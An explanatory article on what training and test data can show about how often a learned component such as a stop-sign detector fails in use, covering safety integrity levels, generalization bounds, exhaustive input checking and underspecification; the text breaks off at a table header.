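# What training and test data can show about how often a machine-learning component fails in use

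## What a claim about field failures asserts

A learned component is a part of a system whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, such as the software in a car that detects pedestrians or stop signs. To build a stop sign detector, engineers collect labeled images, and an optimization procedure adjusts the parameters of a neural network until its outputs agree with most of the labels. The engineers then freeze the parameters and install the network in the car. Before the car goes on sale, someone has to state how often the detector will fail on the road. That statement is about inputs that do not exist yet, but the evidence for it comes from images already collected. Statisticians, machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have all worked on this inference, often using the same word for different quantities, so the terms need careful definition.

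### From training images to the road

To build the stop-sign detector, engineers drive cars with cameras through several cities, and annotators draw a box around every sign in the recorded images and label it. The engineers train the detector on most of these images. The rest form the test set, which they use to measure failures and keep out of both training and the choice between candidate models. After the test, the detector goes into customers' cars, where no annotator checks its output and a missed sign may leave no trace.

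Such a detector will miss some signs. The US National Academies, in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), attribute the errors of learned vision systems partly to images made ambiguous by distance, fog or low light, and partly to the learning itself. Training data may leave out some conditions of use. The National Academies give the example of a detector trained on the clearer pictures of stop signs in a public image collection, which would have difficulty with those taken in harsher conditions. Training also tends to favor common cases over rare ones. A network may rely on an accidental pattern, such as the snow in the background that one classifier used to tell bears from dogs. Annotators also make mistakes.

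A failure here is an output that violates the component's stated safety requirement on an input to which the requirement applies. Suppose the detector must report every unobstructed stop sign facing the car before the car comes within 40 meters. Missing a sign behind a parked truck is not a failure, because the requirement covers only unobstructed signs. First reporting a visible sign at 30 meters is a failure, though an ordinary image benchmark would score it as a correct detection. Researchers often use a broader definition. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use the probability of misclassification per random input, which includes every misclassification whether or not it endangers anyone. They point out that counting only safety-relevant failures does not require different statistical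 reasoning.

Two terms describe the conditions of use. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which the system is meant to operate, for instance city streets at up to 60 km/h in any weather. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that the component receives in use, so it includes how often rain, dusk or bent signs occur within the ODD. A fleet in Phoenix and a fleet in Minneapolis can share an ODD but have very different profiles, and the same detector will fail at different rates in the two cities.

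The probability of failure on demand (pfd), written *x*, is the chance that the component fails on one randomly drawn operational input. For the stop-sign detector a demand is one encounter with a sign. Let *Q(i)* be the probability that input *i* comes up in use, and let *f(i)* equal 1 if the component fails on *i* and 0 if it does not. Then

*x* = Σ *Q(i)* · *f(i)*, summed over all inputs *i*.

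A frozen network normally gives the same output for the same input, so *f* is fixed at release, but nobody knows *f* in full or *Q* exactly. *Evaluation of Software Dependability* (Littlewood, 1996) says that ordinary software is uncertain for the same two reasons, because engineers do not know which inputs cause failure or which inputs will arrive.

### Three numbers for one detector

Suppose the test set contains 10,000 images, each of a different sign, and the detector fails on 30 of them. People make at least three different claims based on this result.

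The detector failed on 30 of the 10,000 test images, or 0.3%. This rate describes how this detector performed on those images, so calculating it requires no statistical inference if the labels are correct and the definition of failure is settled.

A claim about the expected failure probability under the distribution that produced the test set concerns images that nobody has collected. Another 10,000 images from the same kind of drives might yield 24 failures, or 37. To draw conclusions about the distribution from one sample, statisticians usually assume that test cases are independent of each other and all come from the same distribution (the i.i.d. assumption). They can then compute a confidence bound, an upper limit on the failure rate. For 30 failures in 10,000 the 95% upper bound is about 0.41%. The 95% means that if engineers repeated the whole exercise with fresh test sets, the limit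 would fall below the true rate in at most 5% of the repetitions. It does not mean that this particular detector has a 95% probability of being good enough. Calculating that probability would also require some prior belief about the detector.

The field failure rate is how often the component fails in real use, per demand, per frame or per hour. Here the operational profile comes in. Say that 9,900 of the test images show clear weather, with 20 failures, and 100 show snow, with 10 failures. The detector then fails on 0.2% of signs in clear weather and on 10% in snow. Take those two rates at face value and put the detector in a fleet that meets every fifth sign in snow:

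*x* = 0.8 × 0.002 + 0.2 × 0.10 ≈ 0.022.

That is about seven times the test score. If a car passes five stop signs per hour, it would fail once in 67 hours of driving at the test score's failure rate, but once in about nine hours in the fleet's own mix of weather. The fleet's failure rate is above the bound of 0.41%, even though the i.i.d. assumption may have held perfectly. The images were independent draws from a single distribution, but that distribution differed from the one in which the fleet drives.

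### Why safety engineers want a number

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective functions working when needed, such as a valve closing when pressure rises or a brake engaging when a person steps into the road. The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes the usual process in *Control systems*. Engineers identify the hazards, estimate the risk of each, work out how much reduction would make that risk tolerable, and assign the reduction to particular systems. Without a number for each system, they can't tell whether the reductions add up to enough.

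The automation supplier Omron explains in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* that the required pfd is the tolerable hazard rate *h* divided by the demand rate *d*. If pressure in a vessel exceeds its limit once in ten years, and the operator can tolerate one rupture in 5,000 years, the protective function may fail on at most one demand in 500.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs) and expresses them in two units. According to HSE, the target is a probability of failure on demand for a function that has to act no more than once a year (low-demand mode), and a failure rate per hour for a function used more often or continuously. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the per-demand range for each level with the matching risk reduction,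 and the glossary of the software vendor itemis gives the ranges in both units.

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | above 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | above 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | above 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
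| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | above 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The second edition of the standard, published in 2010, is in force. Voting on the third edition is due to close on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and the 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). A draft of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour as the lowest targets for a single system, on the grounds that these are what relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

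A car meets stop signs every day, so a function that depends on the detector belongs in the per-hour column. At five signs per hour, the test score of 0.3% gives 0.015 failures per hour, about 1,500 times the highest rate that even SIL 1 allows. This figure alone doesn't determine whether the car is safe, because a SIL applies to a whole safety function, such as stopping at the line, and a map, a second sensor or a later frame may compensate for what the detector missed. The unit matters a great deal, since 0.3% per demand would fall within the SIL 2 band for a function that rarely has to act.

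Engineers can calculate these figures for hardware. A valve that develops a hidden dangerous fault 2.1 times per million hours, and that technicians test once a year, has such a fault about 0.9% of the time. The 61508 Association calculates a pfd of 1.29 × 10⁻³ for a pressure-protection system with three transmitters, duplicated logic and two valves. A larger allowance for faults that affect several transmitters or input modules at once raises the figure to 1.40 × 10⁻³. If the calculation also assumes that yearly tests reveal only 85% to 98% of the hidden faults, depending on the part, the figure rises to 3.39 × 10⁻³. All three results fall within SIL 2, but only the first two meet the vessel's target, given above, of one failure in 500 demands. Even in this well-understood case, the answer depends on assumptions from outside the formula.

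No such calculation can be made for conventional software. Software does not wear out and, as Littlewood put it, is pure design, so its failures always result from design faults and the reliability theory developed for hardware does not apply. Safety engineers call such failures systematic. The IEC draft acknowledges that nobody can in general quantify their probability, but allows developers to claim that a function achieves its numerical target if they have met all the requirements of the standard. So when a supplier describes software as suitable for SIL 3, this normally means that the supplier specified, reviewed and tested it by the methods prescribed for SIL 3, not that anyone observed fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours.

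Littlewood cites a requirement for flight-critical avionics of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, or one failure in about 114,000 years of operation. He considered the problem of validating such a rate insurmountable. More modest targets are easier to confirm by measurement. The software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England at first had to achieve a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴. After doubts about whether anyone could demonstrate this, a new analysis of the plant showed that 10⁻³ would be enough, which Littlewood thought testing could in principle confirm. He considered it weak to argue instead from the quality of the development process, and when he wrote, there was no good evidence that particular methods produce reliable software.

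A learned component is also software, and its failures are systematic. But assurance by process requires a written specification that reviewers can check the code against, and the National Academies observe that a learned component has a set of training examples instead. That set can never cover every combination of inputs. Formal proof methods do not scale to large networks, so most of the evidence has to come from testing. Engineers must therefore rely on measured failure rates again. These rates are easier to measure than those of avionics software because current learned components fail often enough for failures to appear in a test of ordinary size.

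### The chain of premises

An engineer can infer a failure rate on the road from 30 failures in 10,000 images only if all of the following are true.

1. The labels and the definition of failure are right. If an annotator overlooked the same faded sign that the detector missed, the test records a failure as a success.
2. The test cases played no part in training or in selecting the model. If engineers pick the best of fifty candidates by their scores on the test set, the winner's score is partly luck and will not repeat itself in use.
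3. There are enough test cases. With too few, even a perfect result leaves room for a bad detector: 100 signs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of nearly 3%.
4. The cases are independent, or the analysis corrects for their dependence. A thousand consecutive frames of one sign may carry no more information than a handful of separate signs (their effective sample size), and a bound that counts them as a thousand comes out far too low.
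5. The cases match the operational profile. If they do not, there is a distribution shift, and the bound, however tight, describes some other population of inputs.
6. The model and its environment stay the same. After a retrained network, a new camera or a redesigned sign, the old result describes a combination that is no longer on the road.

The i.i.d. assumption covers the fourth premise but only part of the fifth, since it requires one common distribution without specifying which. The 5% error allowance in a confidence bound covers even less, only bad luck in drawing the sample. It does not account for wrong labels or the absence of snow from the data, and a larger test set of the same kind tightens the bound without fixing either problem.

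The National Academies recommend that a separate team specify and collect the data for verification. This helps support some of the premises by making it harder for test cases to leak into training, but no such arrangement can guarantee the premises about the future. The National Academies note that the measured error rates of detectors for unfamiliar objects are valid only if the known novelties are representative of those still to come, and that nobody can test this before deployment.

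How much a mismatch matters depends on the target pfd. Suppose one kind of sign turns up once in 100,000 encounters, is absent from the test set, and the detector always fails on it. It adds 10⁻⁵ to the pfd, which is negligible if the target is 10⁻² but ten times the whole allowance if the target is 10⁻⁶. This is why Littlewood regarded the representativeness of test inputs as a serious issue for the highest reliability claims.

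## What generalization bounds promise and how large they are

A detector usually makes fewer errors on the images that trained it than on new ones, because training adjusted its parameters to fit those images. The generalization gap is the difference between its training error and its expected error on new data from the same distribution. Since the 1970s, learning theorists have looked for formulas that give an upper bound on this gap using only the training data and a measure of the model's flexibility. If these bounds were small for neural networks, an engineer could derive an error rate from the training run alone.

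Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, define a generalization bound as an upper limit on the true error that holds with high probability. Let *R(h)* be the true error of model *h*, meaning the probability of a wrong output on a fresh example from the distribution that produced the training data. Let *R̂(h)* be the model's error rate on the *n* training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of those examples,

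*R(h)* ≤ *R̂(h)* + ε(*n*, δ).

The term ε shrinks with more data and grows with the model's flexibility. If δ is 5%, the inequality fails for at most one training set in twenty. Most such bounds depend on the i.i.d. assumption.

### From one model to a whole class

Suppose first that the engineers fixed the model before they saw any of the *n* examples. Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far the observed error rate can fall below the true one. Its proof takes three steps.

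1. Let *ℓᵢ* be 1 if the model errs on example *i* and 0 otherwise. The observed rate is more than ε too low exactly when the sum of all *R* − *ℓᵢ* exceeds *n*ε. By Markov's inequality the probability of this is, for any *t* > 0, at most e^(−*tn*ε) times the expected value of e^(*t* · sum).
2. Because the examples are independent, that expected value is a product of *n* factors. Hoeffding's lemma limits each factor to e^(*t*²/8).
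3. The total exponent, −*tn*ε + *nt*²/8, is smallest at *t* = 4ε, which leaves a probability of at most e^(−2*n*ε²).

Setting this equal to δ gives ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*). For 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, ε is 1.2 percentage points.

Training breaks the premise of the first step, since the procedure looks at the examples and picks a model that does well on them. The remedy is to demand that the inequality hold for every model the procedure could have picked. Call this set *H* and let |*H*| be the number of models in it. The probability that at least one of them looks better than it is by more than ε is at most the sum of the individual probabilities (the union bound), so it is at most |*H*| · e^(−2*n*ε²). Setting that equal to δ gives the simplest generalization bound:

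ε = √((ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*).

ε grows slowly with the number of candidate models because that number enters the bound through a logarithm. With 10,000 examples, picking the best of 1,000 candidate models raises ε from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points, and picking the best of a million raises it to 2.9.

A neural network has far more possible states. With one million parameters of 32 bits each, it has 2^32,000,000, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22.2 million. With one million training examples, ε is √(22.2 million / 2 million) ≈ 3.3, so the formula guarantees only that the true error is at most the training error plus 330 percentage points. Such a bound is vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 100%. Reducing ε to one percentage point would take about 110 billion training examples. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes vacuous bounds for modern networks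 largely to their very large number of parameters.

The analyst can avoid this problem if the trained network turns out to be simple. A code fixed in advance can give models with short descriptions a larger share of δ, instead of dividing it equally among all models. For a model that takes *L* bits to write down, *L* · ln 2 then replaces ln|*H*| in the formula. With a million examples, a term of five percentage points requires a description of at most 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes, for a network whose parameters fill four million bytes. A term of one point requires at most 36 bytes. Compression bounds follow this idea, and they are useful only if the network can be compressed a great deal. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) still uses the formula with ln|*H*|, but first replaces the language model with a member of a much smaller finite class, and adds further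 terms for what the replacement loses.

### Counting labelings, and why counting fails

If the parameters are real numbers, the class is infinite and ln|*H*| is useless. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this in 1971 by counting labelings instead of models, since two models that give the same labels on all the examples at hand are interchangeable. The VC dimension *d* of a class of yes/no classifiers is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three points (not in a row) in all eight ways, but they cannot split any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. On *n* > *d* inputs a class produces at most (e*n*/*d*)^*d* labelings, and the logarithm of this number takes the place of ln|*H*|. One common form of the resulting bound is

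ε = √(2*d* · ln(e*n*/*d*) / *n*) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*).

A linear rule on ten measurements has *d* = 11, and with 10,000 examples ε is about 14 percentage points, which is loose but still informative. For neural networks, *d* usually exceeds the number of training examples, and Bazinet and colleagues describe VC bounds for deep networks as intractable or vacuous.

Both the finite-class bound and the VC bound depend on uniform convergence, meaning that the training error is close to the true error for all models in the class at once. In 2017, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether uniform convergence could explain the success of deep learning (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*). They gave random labels to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. A network with about 1.6 million parameters learned the random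 labels perfectly but classified only about 10% of test images correctly, the rate expected from guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network also fitted them perfectly and classified about 86% of test images correctly.

A bound that depends only on the class of models and the number of examples has the same value in both runs. That value must be at least 90 percentage points, the gap in the run with random labels, even though the gap in the run with true labels was only 14. Any useful bound must depend on which labels the network learned, or on which of the many possible networks the training procedure found.

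Nagarajan and Kolter argued in 2019 that a bound can be uselessly large even if it counts only the networks that the training procedure tends to produce from this kind of data (*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*). They used two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell which sphere a point lies on. It rarely erred on new points. Then they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The moved points are as typical a sample as the original ones, yet the network misclassified nearly all of them. Uniform convergence, in the two-sided form they studied, requires the error on a typical sample to be close to the true error for every network that training might produce, so any bound based on it must allow a gap of almost 100%. They proved the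 same for a simpler linear model, however narrowly the class is restricted to what training produces. Their examples show that a bound can be useless even when the true gap is small, but not that every real task behaves this way.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". PAC-Bayes bounds replace the count of models with a measure of how much the training data changed the choice. Before seeing the data, the analyst fixes a probability distribution *P* over models, the prior. After training, the analyst describes the result by another distribution *Q*, the posterior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(*Q*‖*P*), the average of ln(*Q(h)*/*P(h)*) over models drawn from *Q*, measures how far the posterior has moved. In the form that Bazinet and colleagues give, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all *Q* at once,

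average *R* under *Q* ≤ average *R̂* under *Q* + √((KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(2√*n*/δ)) / 2*n*).

If *P* is uniform over a finite class and *Q* puts all its weight on one model, the KL term equals ln|*H*| and the bound is almost the same as the earlier bound for finite classes. Spreading *Q* over many models can make the bound tighter. If many networks with slightly different parameters perform about equally well, the posterior can cover all of them, and it is then much closer to the prior. A poorly chosen prior makes the bound looser, but the bound remains valid as long as the prior was chosen without using the training data.

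Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks this way in 2017 (*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds*). They searched for the posterior that minimized the bound. They trained a network with 471,000 parameters on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The KL term was 5,144, while they estimated the VC dimension at about 26 million. With a training error of 2.8%, the formula above gives a limit of about 24%, and the sharper version of the inequality that they used gives 16.1%. The test error was 3.4%. When they trained on random labels, the bound rose to 135%, so the method can distinguish a network that has learned a pattern from one that has memorized noise.

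However, the 16.1% applies to a network that draws new parameters from *Q* for every input, whereas a network installed in a car would have fixed parameters. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) raises this objection against most of the bounds that followed, and notes that others cover only a compressed version of the network. One of them holds for a language model with parameters rounded to 2 bits, not for the model that people use. The alternative bound in that paper applies to the network as trained, but Bazinet and colleagues call its guarantees vacuous. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, instead build the certificate into the training objective of the network they certify.

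### The tightest bounds of 2025 and 2026

Bounds have since become substantially tighter on small benchmarks. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) compares bounds for six models on MNIST, from a linear classifier with 7,850 parameters to a network with 4.2 million. The classical PAC-Bayes bounds exceed 100% for models with about 100,000 parameters or more. The paper's own bound does not depend on the number of parameters. For deep networks it is 8.8% to 9.4%, compared with a test error of 0.8% to 1.0%.

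The tightest figures come from Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*. They divide the training data into five parts, set one part aside and train a second network on the other four. Then they measure three rates:

- how often a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels an image by the most similar ones in the second network's internal representation, errs on the images set aside;
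- how often this classifier and the second network disagree on those images;
- how often the second network and the network to be deployed disagree on a separate set of unlabeled images.

The deployed network can err on an image only if the nearest-neighbor classifier errs on it or one of the two disagreements occurs. Adding the upper limits for these three rates therefore gives an upper limit for the deployed network's error rate. For networks trained from scratch, this limit is 2.6% on MNIST, 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. These limits apply to a frozen, unmodified network.

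Göring and colleagues get lower figures without training a network on the task. They use DINOv2, an image network that others had trained on different data, to represent the images in the new dataset. They then build a nearest-neighbor classifier from 80% of the dataset and evaluate it on the remaining 20%. The table lists these results alongside the earlier ones.

| Work | Task | What the bound covers | Measured error | Bound |
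|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two groups of digits | network with random parameters | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* | MNIST | deep convolutional networks | 0.8–1.0% | 8.8–9.4% |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | nearest-neighbor classifier on DINOv2 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | nearest-neighbor classifier on DINOv2 | 10.4% | 12.1% |
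| Göring and colleagues | ImageNet, 1,000 categories | nearest-neighbor classifier on DINOv2 | 20.9% | 23.1% |

The last three rows are tight because they are test results. The classifier never saw the 20% of images on which the team evaluated it, so it counts as a single model fixed in advance and the ln|*H*| term disappears. Even the bounds for networks trained from scratch depend on labeled images that the second network did not see. Testing the second network on those images would normally give a tighter bound than the sum of the first two rates. Göring and colleagues use the sum because its separate terms show where in the network generalization succeeds or fails. So the best recent bounds have become tight largely by using held-out data much as a test does, and an engineer who has a test set can compute exact binomial bounds from it directly.

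A bound of 1.4% would lie in the SIL 1 band for a function that rarely has to act. But the stop-sign detector meets five signs an hour, so at 1.4% it could fail 0.07 times per hour, which is 7,000 times the highest rate SIL 1 allows in continuous use. A better network would not help much with the same amount of data. With 10,000 evaluation images and no errors, the formula behind the DINOv2 rows still gives about 0.14%, which is too high for SIL 3 even for a function that rarely has to act. For a network trained from scratch, the sum of three terms is at least about 0.5%.

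For language models, some bounds now improve as the models grow. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) considers models trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. In larger models the loss varies less from token to token, and each parameter seems to hold less information, so the models compress better and the bound falls. The bound relies on an inequality for sequences because the tokens in a text are not independent. *Requential Coding* (2026) obtains smaller bounds with a better compression method, which also works for larger models where rounding the parameters gives no useful result. But these bounds limit the average loss per token, which measures how well the model predicts text, and no formula converts that loss into how often the model gives a dangerous answer.

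### Bounds as evidence for certification

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) already calls for quantified generalization bounds in its guidance. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), EASA also acknowledges there that bounds from learning theory are typically too loose for large networks. Researchers have tried several ways to make these bounds usable.

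*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (Kaindl and Kramer, 2020) proposes using the bound directly in the hazard analysis. Engineers train the component, estimate its error probability in controlled experiments and compute a generalization bound. They then trace how an error of the component can lead to a hazard, and compare the resulting hazard probability with the tolerable hazard rate. If the bound is not good enough, they add training data, especially rare and difficult cases, and repeat the procedure.

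The proposal has no worked example, but the stop-sign detector can provide one. If the tolerable rate is 10⁻⁵ failures per hour and the car passes five signs per hour, the detector may fail on at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ of signs. With the finite-class bound and a million 32-bit parameters, the loop would end after about 3 × 10¹⁸ training images. The loop also weakens the guarantee. Kaindl and Kramer concede that adding hand-picked cases may violate the assumption that training and test data have the same distribution. And engineers who stop at the first bound that passes have had several chances to pass by luck, so they would have to divide δ among all the rounds. When the paper appeared, the best bounds differed from measured errors by orders of magnitude but ranked models in roughly the right order. Kaindl and Kramer suggest using them to choose between candidate models, a much less demanding use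 than certification.

*Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (Walker and Lomuscio, 2024) uses formal verification to get a tighter bound from the same test cases. Formal verification can prove that a network gives the same, correct answer everywhere in some neighborhood of an input. Let *p* be the probability that a random input falls in a region covered by such proofs. The network makes no errors in that region, so the remaining uncertainty concerns only the other inputs. Walker and Lomuscio calculate that for 100 test cases, a test error of 5% and δ = 5%, *p* = 0.12 lowers the bound by 30%. Engineers would need about twice as many test cases to achieve the same reduction by testing alone.

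These gains come from numerically evaluating an expression in the paper. The paper also proves an explicit formula, but it gives a much smaller gain. With 100 test cases and *p* = 0.1, the added term falls from 12.2 to 11.7 percentage points. If 10 of the 100 cases fall in the verified region, applying Hoeffding's inequality to the other 90 and multiplying by the 90% of inputs they represent gives 11.6 points, which supports the smaller gain.

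The method also needs a verified region chosen independently of the test cases, whereas verification tools usually work on small neighborhoods around those cases. The engineers could choose the region using other data, but they would still have to estimate *p* from yet another sample. For images, *p* is probably tiny, because a new photograph will hardly ever differ from a stored one by only the slight change in pixel values that a proof covers. Walker and Lomuscio say that how useful their result is depends on verifying regions with substantial probability, and they leave practical application to later work.

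*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) applies formal methods to training itself. It starts from algorithmic stability. If replacing one training example hardly changes the losses of the resulting model, the model cannot have memorized its examples, and its generalization gap must be small. For neural networks, the worst possible change is normally impossible to compute. The paper uses a technique that follows training step by step and keeps an interval for every parameter, wide enough to contain that parameter's value for any dataset that differs from the real one in up to *k* examples. It then uses these intervals to calculate how much the loss on a given input could change.

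A correction then extends the result from this one dataset to the distribution. At the default setting and 95% confidence, it multiplies the certified quantity by about 3.9. The method was tested on small networks and on classifiers built on top of larger ones, such as ones that separate odd from even digits or detect hate speech from a language model's internal representations. Its bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other bounds that require no unproven approximation.

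But the main result limits the *expected* gap, averaged over all the training sets that the engineers might have drawn. It describes the training procedure, whereas the safety engineer has one detector from one training set. The paper also sketches a much looser bound for the model actually trained. This bound takes the largest possible change in loss over every conceivable training set of the same size and multiplies it by 1 + √(2*n* · ln(1/δ)), which is about 246 for 10,000 examples. The intervals widen with each layer and each training step, so deep networks and long training runs can make the result vacuous. If the intervals have no finite limit, there is no bound.

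### Checking every input

For some components, engineers can avoid the inference. Christensen and colleagues studied networks for airborne collision avoidance, which advise a pilot to turn, climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A separate calculation has already produced a table of the correct advice for each situation. The table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, but a current flight management computer has only 512 MB, so engineers train networks to reproduce the table.

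The team used two simplified open-source systems. The horizontal one consists of 40 networks with 53,792 possible inputs each, and the vertical one of nine networks with 4,053,465 inputs each. The team ran every network on all of its inputs and compared the outputs with the original table. On average, the networks matched the table on 99.65% of the inputs in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one. The team put each input with a wrong answer into a small lookup table, which the finished system checks before it uses the network. This combination, called a Safety Net, takes up 4.8 MiB for the horizontal system and 223 MiB for the vertical one, and agrees with the original table on every listed input.

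The generalization gap is zero because the training set is the entire input space. In the formula *x* = Σ *Q(i)* · *f(i)*, every *f(i)* is known to be 0, so the sum is 0 for any operational profile. No statistical bound gives this result. A weak network only makes the lookup table larger.

The guarantee covers only the grid points. Real distances and angles vary continuously, and the system replaces each measured situation with the nearest listed one. The original table-based systems instead interpolated between neighboring entries, and an earlier version of the method, by other researchers, proved agreement for continuous regions. A separate analysis would have to establish whether the advice for the nearest grid point is good enough for the actual situation and whether the table itself is correct.

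The other limit is the number of possible inputs. The simplified horizontal system fixes the speeds of both aircraft at a single value. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full collision avoidance standards would require about 10⁸ to 10⁹ states per network, which is still feasible to enumerate, though the lookup table would be considerably larger. Enumerating every image a camera could produce is not feasible. There are about 10^2466 possible grayscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, a resolution far too coarse for driving, and no table lists which of them show a stop sign.

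### What a tight bound leaves open

A component with a camera therefore still depends on statistical bounds, which limit an average over a single distribution. Göring and colleagues write that their certificates extend to distribution shift, because they also obtain non-vacuous ones on ImageNet-V2, a later collection of images for the same 1,000 categories. The bound for DINOv2 is 43.0% there, against 23.1% on the original ImageNet. But they built a new nearest-neighbor classifier from ImageNet-V2 images and evaluated it on other ImageNet-V2 images. The result is a separate certificate that required labeled data from the new distribution, and it is not evidence that the first certificate carried over. They attribute the wider margin between error and bound, 5.5 percentage points instead of 2.2, to the harder setting. Most of it follows from the sample size, since the evaluation used a fifth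 of ImageNet-V2's 10,000 images and their formula gives about 5.5 points for 2,000 images.

Even on the original distribution, failures can be concentrated in one group. A detector with an average true error of 1.4% could fail on every sign in a group, as long as that group makes up no more than 1.4% of the distribution. As with the snowy signs, a fleet that encounters this group more often will have a higher failure rate, even though the bound is still correct for the original distribution.

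## Why the data alone do not fix the model's behavior

A dataset can cover every condition in the ODD in the right proportion, and a detector trained on it can still fail often. A developer may argue from the dataset anyway, because generalization bounds for camera networks are too loose for most safety targets. In the formula *x* = Σ *Q(i)* · *f(i)*, completeness and representativeness concern *Q*, the frequency of each input, whereas *f* records the inputs on which the trained network fails. If an engineer stops training after a single step, the detector will do little better than guessing, even though the dataset is just as complete and representative.

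### Many functions fit the same data

A finite set of examples leaves most of a function undetermined. Suppose 20 yes/no features completely described every image, and the model gave a yes/no output for each one. A real photograph has far more features, but even here there would be 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs. A dataset with 10,000 different inputs determines the output for those and leaves it undetermined for the other 1,038,576, so 2^1,038,576 functions fit the data without error.

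The data alone do not determine which of these functions training returns. The architecture determines what the network can represent. The optimizer, its settings, when engineers stop training, and the random seed also affect the result. The seed sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a standard epidemic model that has only two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days *D* that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, nearly everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*. Early case counts therefore determine only this difference. If infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day, β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 fits the counts, and so does β = 0.7 with *D* = 2. The model's formula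 for the peak share of the population infected at once, 1 − (1 + ln(β*D*))/(β*D*), gives 30% for *D* = 10 but only 4.5% for *D* = 2. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the value of *D* from which they started the search.

Functions that agree on the data can also have different failure rates in the field. For example, a set of 10,000 sign images, half of them stop signs, is split into 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. Every stop sign in the set is red and octagonal, and no other sign is either. One training run produces a rule that detects octagonal outlines, and another produces a rule that detects red. Both rules classify every image correctly. In the city where the fleet drives, the outline rule misses the 0.1% of stop signs that are too bent to have an octagonal outline, while the color rule misses the 2% that have faded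 until they no longer look red.

| | Outline rule | Color rule |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 8,000 training images | 0 | 0 |
| Errors on 2,000 test images | 0 | 0 |
| Faded stop signs (2% of encounters) | detects them | misses them |
| Bent stop signs (0.1% of encounters) | misses them | detects them |
| Probability of failure on demand | 0.1% | 2% |
| Average driving time per failure, at five stop signs an hour | 200 hours | 10 hours |

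This dataset is not representative. A random sample of the city's signs would have put about 20 faded stop signs into the test set, and the color rule would have missed them all. Testing a rule on 1,000 randomly sampled stop signs without a failure would limit its pfd to about 0.3% at 95% confidence. But that limit comes from running the rule on the sample and counting its failures. Knowing only that the sample is representative does not distinguish the two rules. And if only one stop sign in 100,000 had faded, a random sample of 5,000 stop signs would still have a 95% chance of containing no faded ones.

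### Retraining with a different seed

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently in use. To test whether production-grade systems have this problem, they retrained each model several times, usually changing only the random seed, and confirmed that the held-out scores were nearly equal. They then ran every copy on stress tests, which are labeled inputs that depart from the training distribution in a way that matters for the application.

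For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common network, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a bigger image collection, varying the seed and how the initial values were set. One stress test applies strong artificial corruptions to the standard test images. Another, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the copies' mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between them in percentage points.

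| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
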